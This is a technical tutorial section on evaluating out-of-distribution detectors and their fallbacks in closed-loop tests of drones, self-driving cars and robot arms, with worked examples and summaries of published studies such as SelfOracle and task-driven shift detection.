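Using the real fallback is the step researchers most often leave out. Ferreira and colleagues found that in most studies of monitors for machine learning, the alert is a simple flag and nobody examines what the system does next. Complex systems that rely on vision usually default to braking or handing control to a person. A simulated person should take a realistic time to react and sometimes react wrongly. If the simulator treats every alarm as an instant and harmless stop, the test will miss any crashes that the fallback would cause.

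The tester records five things for each pair of runs:

| Quantity | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Failure averted | The system fails with the detector disconnected but not with it connected |
| Failure caused | The system fails only with the detector connected |
| Needless intervention | The fallback starts, although the disconnected run ends safely |
| Warning time | Time from the first alarm to the failure, both in the disconnected run |
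| Task completion | Whether the system finishes its job in each run |

### Twenty crashes averted and two caused

Suppose a team tests a delivery drone in 200 scenarios (the numbers are invented). With the detector disconnected, the drone crashes 30 times. With it connected, 20 of those crashes don't happen, but the fallback causes 2 new ones.

| | Connected: crash | Connected: no crash |
|---|---|---|
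| Disconnected: crash | 10 | 20 |
| Disconnected: no crash | 2 | 168 |

With the detector, the drone crashes 12 times instead of 30. If we count only alarms that come in time, recall is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Recall would be the same whether the fallback caused no crashes or 50.

Pairing also makes the result more precise. The crash rate falls by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4.6 to 13.4 points. If the team had tested each version of the drone on a different set of 200 scenarios and got the same totals, the interval would be about 3 to 15 points, because some of the difference could come from one set being harder.

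Suppose the fallback also started in 34 of the 170 scenarios that would have ended safely, including the two with new crashes, and that each landing ended the delivery. The drone then completes 136 deliveries instead of 170. Whether that is acceptable depends on the false alarm limit in the system's requirements.

The two new crashes matter more than they seem to, because testers usually choose difficult scenarios. Without the detector, 15% of these scenarios end in a crash, far more than any operator would accept in service. The detector prevents two thirds of those crashes but causes a crash in about 1.2% of the other scenarios. If both rates stayed the same in service, the detector would reduce crashes only if more than about 1.7% of flights would otherwise crash. If 1 in 1,000 would otherwise crash, it would prevent about 67 crashes in 100,000 flights and cause over 1,100. Ordinary flights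 would probably trigger fewer alarms than difficult scenarios, so the detector should cause fewer crashes than this, but the team needs to test a large set of ordinary flights, as well as the difficult scenarios, to measure how many.

### What 300 runs without a failure allow

A team might run its monitored system 300 times without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 300 runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. In general, n independent runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. To support a limit of one collision in 100,000 flight hours, the team would need about 300,000 hours without a collision.

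The runs also have to be independent and typical of the conditions in which the system will be used. Flying down the same street 300 times with different gusts of wind gives little evidence about how the system will perform on other streets.

### Steering errors that build up

Closed-loop tests take far more resources than tests on labelled datasets, so it helps to know how often the two give different results. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studied this for networks that steer a car. The offline tests compared a network's predictions with a dataset that others had collected without using the network. In the online tests, the network drove in a closed loop.

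In an earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the same team generated 50 random scenarios, including some with rain, snow and fog, and tested each both offline and online. They accepted an offline result if the average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and an online result if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

A network can easily pass the offline test and fail the online one. If a car has 2.7 metres between its axles and the network turns the front wheels one degree too far to the right, the car will be about 1.3 metres off course after 20 metres unless something corrects it. This error doesn't build up in the offline test, because every image comes from a car that someone else drove properly. In the online test, the network receives images from the wrong part of the lane. It may steer back, or it may steer even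 worse because its training images contained few such views.

In the 2021 study, offline testing missed many of the safety violations that appeared online, but large offline errors always led to severe violations online. It therefore makes sense to fix a network that does badly offline before running simulations. A network that does well offline still needs to be simulated, because it may still cause violations online.

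This pattern may not hold for detectors, because the studies compared steering networks. A detector can have poor recall on a dataset and still prevent most crashes if the errors it misses are harmless, like the distant bird.

### Predicting crashes without preventing them

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor that warns when a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road. This early study in simulated driving came close to a closed-loop test but did not test a fallback.

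SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image with an autoencoder trained on normal driving. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive, skewed quantities, to the reconstruction errors on normal images. They set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of normal images would exceed it. In one example, the average error works out to 0.038, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 0.065. During driving, SelfOracle averages the error over several images so that a single odd one doesn't trigger an alarm.

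The team used three driving networks on three tracks in a simulator from Udacity, an online education company. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition matched the training data. The other seven added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the day-night cycle with one of the three weather types. When a car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back and the network drove on.

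The team then cut the recordings into windows of 30 images, or about three seconds. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm in the window that ended 50 images, or more than four seconds, before each crash or exit from the road. The gap represents the time a fallback would need. The next table gives the results for the autoencoder that raised an alarm in the most of these windows at the looser threshold.

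| Chosen false alarm rate | Crashes and exits predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a 77% prediction rate for crashes and exits and a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, but no row of the results has both figures. At the threshold where the detector predicts 77%, it raises false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows, or roughly one per minute of normal driving. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes, but the detector then misses almost half of the crashes and exits.

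The abstract also says that SelfOracle can predict misbehaviour up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues themselves urge caution about this result. Their simulator made the weather worse gradually, so the images were already unusual long before a crash, and a detector that raises an alarm six seconds ahead may be responding only to heavy rain.

In the 2019 version of this work, the team scored recorded images and left the fallback to future work. They did not run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, although Ferreira and colleagues cite the work as an example of this. The 77% is therefore the share of crashes and exits that came with an early enough warning. The experiment did not measure how many of them a fallback would have prevented, or how many it would have caused by responding to false alarms.

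A detector's score also depends on the system around it. SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so it works the same way for all three driving networks. At the looser threshold, about a third of its alarms were right for DAVE-2 and Epoch, but only 20% were right for Chauffeur. Chauffeur had 121 windows leading to a crash or exit, compared with 196 and 209 for the other two. Many bad-weather alarms were false for Chauffeur because it handled the weather.

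### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues connected a monitor to a fallback in the driving simulator CARLA. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car uses an object detection model to find pedestrians, and it brakes when one appears in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the contrast of the image falls too low or if objects appear in front of the car implausibly suddenly.

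The team ran this scenario 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare, rain and missing pixels, most of them at several strengths. Each run used 220 images. The team scored the monitor first on whether it caught the model's errors in single images, and then on whether it prevented accidents.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
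| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Under the first scoring, the monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. Under the second, it prevents half of the accidents but cuts the car's useful running time by 80%. The results differ mainly because a single rejection makes the car brake, which ends the run, and the monitor rejects about a quarter of the images (the safety gain plus the availability cost in the first row).

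The second result looks even worse when compared with cancelling 80% of the runs at random before they start, which would lose no more running time and would prevent about 80% of the accidents. However, accidents happened in only 15% of the scenarios, or about eight, and the monitor prevented about four of them. With so few accidents, the true share it would prevent could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

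The fallback was also unrealistic in ways that both helped and hurt the monitor's results. The car stopped instantly, from one image to the next, so an alarm just before the collision was as good as an early one. The car then never started again, although a real car could slow down, check and continue. A gentler fallback might lose far less running time with the same monitor.

Aircraft taxiing provides a more favourable example. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (Cofer et al., 2020) combined four monitors for a network that steers an aircraft on the ground, with emergency braking as the fallback. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the monitored system avoided every case in simulated tests in which the network had steered the aircraft off the runway. Braking suits this task because an aircraft that stops while taxiing is usually safe. But the strength of the result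 depends on the number of cases. If there were 20, for example, avoiding all of them would still be consistent with missing up to 14% of such cases in future.

### Testing whether the task has become harder

The detector in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the results of the task, whereas all of these monitors react to images or to the model's output. It treats new surroundings as OOD only if the robot's average cost there is higher than in the training surroundings. The cost could be 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one, or it could rise as a drone gets closer to an obstacle.

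The method starts during training. The team uses PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a trained policy can do on average than it did on its training examples. (A policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions.) The limit has the form

- limit = average training cost + √R

where R shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and increases with how far training has moved the policy from a starting point chosen before anyone saw the data. For a robot arm trained to pick up 500 simulated mugs, the limit was 0.1. With 99% confidence, the policy therefore fails on at most 10% of mugs from the same distribution.

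In service, the robot makes n attempts and calculates its average cost. The detector raises an alarm if

- average cost > limit + √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

The last term is a margin for bad luck, and δ′ is the accepted chance that luck alone exceeds it. Setting δ′ to 4% and adding the 1% chance that the limit itself is wrong keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. For the robot arm, this works out as follows:

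| Attempts | Margin | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 23 |

When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector flagged the change after four attempts in simulation and three with a real robot arm. A smaller drop in performance takes many more attempts to detect. If the failure rate rose to 30%, ten attempts would usually not be enough to detect it.

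The detector can also declare that the task is no harder than in training, or answer "unknown". The guarantee limits how often the detector raises an alarm when the average cost hasn't risen, and how often it declares the task no harder when the cost has risen. But "unknown" never counts as an error, so a detector that always answered "unknown" would satisfy the guarantee. The low false negative rate therefore doesn't ensure that the detector will notice a harmful change. When failures are rare, the detector also needs many attempts before it can declare the task no harder. With the same settings, the robot arm would need at least 161 attempts without a single failure.

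The guarantee assumes that the attempts are independent and come from one distribution. Ten flights through the same patch of fog don't meet that condition. The guarantee also applies to the average over many attempts, so it gives no assurance about the next flight.

The benefit is that harmless changes cause few alarms. In one test, a simulated drone flew among four randomly placed obstacles and performed almost as well on average as in training. A detector based on the policy's top probability flagged 100% of the test batches as OOD, and one based on its largest raw output flagged 98.6%. The task-driven detector flagged 0.1%. It could also detect wind of about 5 m/s from a fan, which doesn't show up in the drone's depth images. But in ten real flights with narrower gaps between obstacles, there wasn't enough evidence for it to raise an alarm.

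Like D3M, the batch monitor described earlier, this method suits decisions about a fleet or a new site rather than a single flight, because the drone has to perform badly several times before the method raises an alarm. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future to avoid this. An operator can also reduce the harm by choosing a cost that counts near misses, as their drone's cost does, rather than only crashes. Their experiments measured detection and did not include a fallback.

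### When a robot arm tries again

A detector that works during an attempt could stop a robot arm before it drops something. Testers often score these detectors on recorded attempts, by checking whether they raise an alarm in the ones that fail. This can give misleadingly good results if failed attempts last longer than successful ones. Suppose successful attempts take 20 seconds and failed ones run until a 60-second limit. A timer that raises an alarm after 30 seconds would have perfect recall and no false alarms without using any data from the robot. The score should include how early the alarm came and whether the arm could still have recovered.

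The effect of an alarm then depends on the fallback. In another invented example, a policy succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, and a detector stops 24 of the 30 failures and 7 of the successes. After an alarm, the arm moves back and tries again. If the retry works for 12 of the 24 failures and 6 of the 7 interrupted successes, the total rises from 70 to 81. But if the object is unlike anything in the training data, the same policy may well fail in the same way again. If the retry works for only 2 of the 24 failures, the total is 71. The detector has 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate in both cases. A person who takes over, or a different grasping method, might do much better than a retry, and the tester can compare these fallbacks by running the same attempts with each.

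### Simulated fog and real fog

Every simulator differs from the world, and this affects an OOD detector more directly than most other parts of the system. A detector trained on real photographs may reject every simulated image for looking artificial, and the reverse can happen if it was trained on simulated images. Before a closed-loop test, the tester should compare the detector's scores on simulated and real images of similar scenes in normal conditions. If the scores differ greatly, the number of alarms in the simulator is a poor guide to the number in service.

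The simulated physics can also be wrong. Simulated rain may blur the image without making the road slippery, which makes emergency braking look safer than it is.

Some real trials can show how large the gap is between simulation and reality. Farid and colleagues tested a grasping policy trained in simulation on a real arm. As they spread the mugs over a wider area, the detector raised an alarm at a range of 0.4 metres in simulation and 0.5 metres in reality. The agreement is encouraging, but the detector used only the success or failure of each grasp. A detector that uses images would be more sensitive to how realistic the simulated images look.

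A simulator also contains only the dangers that somebody thought to include. The CARLA study varied the image faults widely, but it used the same street and pedestrian each time. As a precaution, a separate team can design some of the scenarios and keep them secret from the people who build the detector. Ferreira and colleagues point out that real data have gaps too.

Operators can learn more by running the detector during ordinary service while it is disconnected, so it can't cause harm. Most flights end safely, so nearly all of its alarms would have triggered needless interventions if it were connected. A few weeks of flights give a much better estimate of the number of these interventions than a simulator can. People still have to label stored flight data to find the errors that the detector missed, but any new dangers they find can become scenarios for the next round of simulation.

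As with error scoring, changing the model requires a new test. In a closed loop, changing the planner or fallback also requires one, even if the model and detector stay the same.

### Finding the part that caused the crash

When the monitored system still crashes, the detector may not be at fault, and the records help to narrow down the cause. Suppose that of the delivery drone's 12 crashes, the fallback caused 2 and the detector failed to avert the other 10. In 6 of those 10 the detector raised no alarm, and in 4 the alarm came too late. These counts still don't show whether a late alarm was the detector's fault or whether the fallback was too slow to use it.

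The tester can find out by replacing one part at a time and running the same 200 scenarios again. A simulator makes this possible because it has the correct answer for every image. A perfect detector raises an alarm as soon as the model makes a dangerous error, and at no other time. An ideal fallback removes the drone from danger the moment an alarm sounds. A perfect perception model gives the planner the correct labels. The results might look like this:

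| Parts used | Crashes in 200 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Real model, no detector | 30 |
| Real model, real detector, real fallback | 12 |
| Real model, perfect detector, real fallback | 5 |
| Real model, real detector, ideal fallback | 6 |
| Real model, perfect detector, ideal fallback | 3 |
| Perfect model, no detector | 3 |

The drone crashes three times even when it has the correct labels, so those crashes come from the planner or the controls. A detector that looks for perception errors can't be expected to prevent them, and the residual hazard doesn't include them.

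A better detector could prevent at most 7 of the 12 crashes with the real fallback, and a better fallback could prevent at most 6 with the real detector. Making both parts perfect prevents 9 crashes rather than 13, because either improvement alone would prevent some of the same crashes that follow late alarms. The team should also compare the runs scenario by scenario, since two versions of the drone can crash the same number of times but in different scenarios.

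The comparison with random rejection from the previous section also applies here. If the drone also crashes about 12 times with random alarms at the same overall rate, the operator could get the same benefit more easily by cancelling flights in bad weather.

The same tests help engineers decide what to improve next. If 11 crashes had still occurred with the perfect detector, instead of 5, improving recall would have prevented at most one crash. In that case, the engineers would do better to make the drone stop faster or lower its speed limit.
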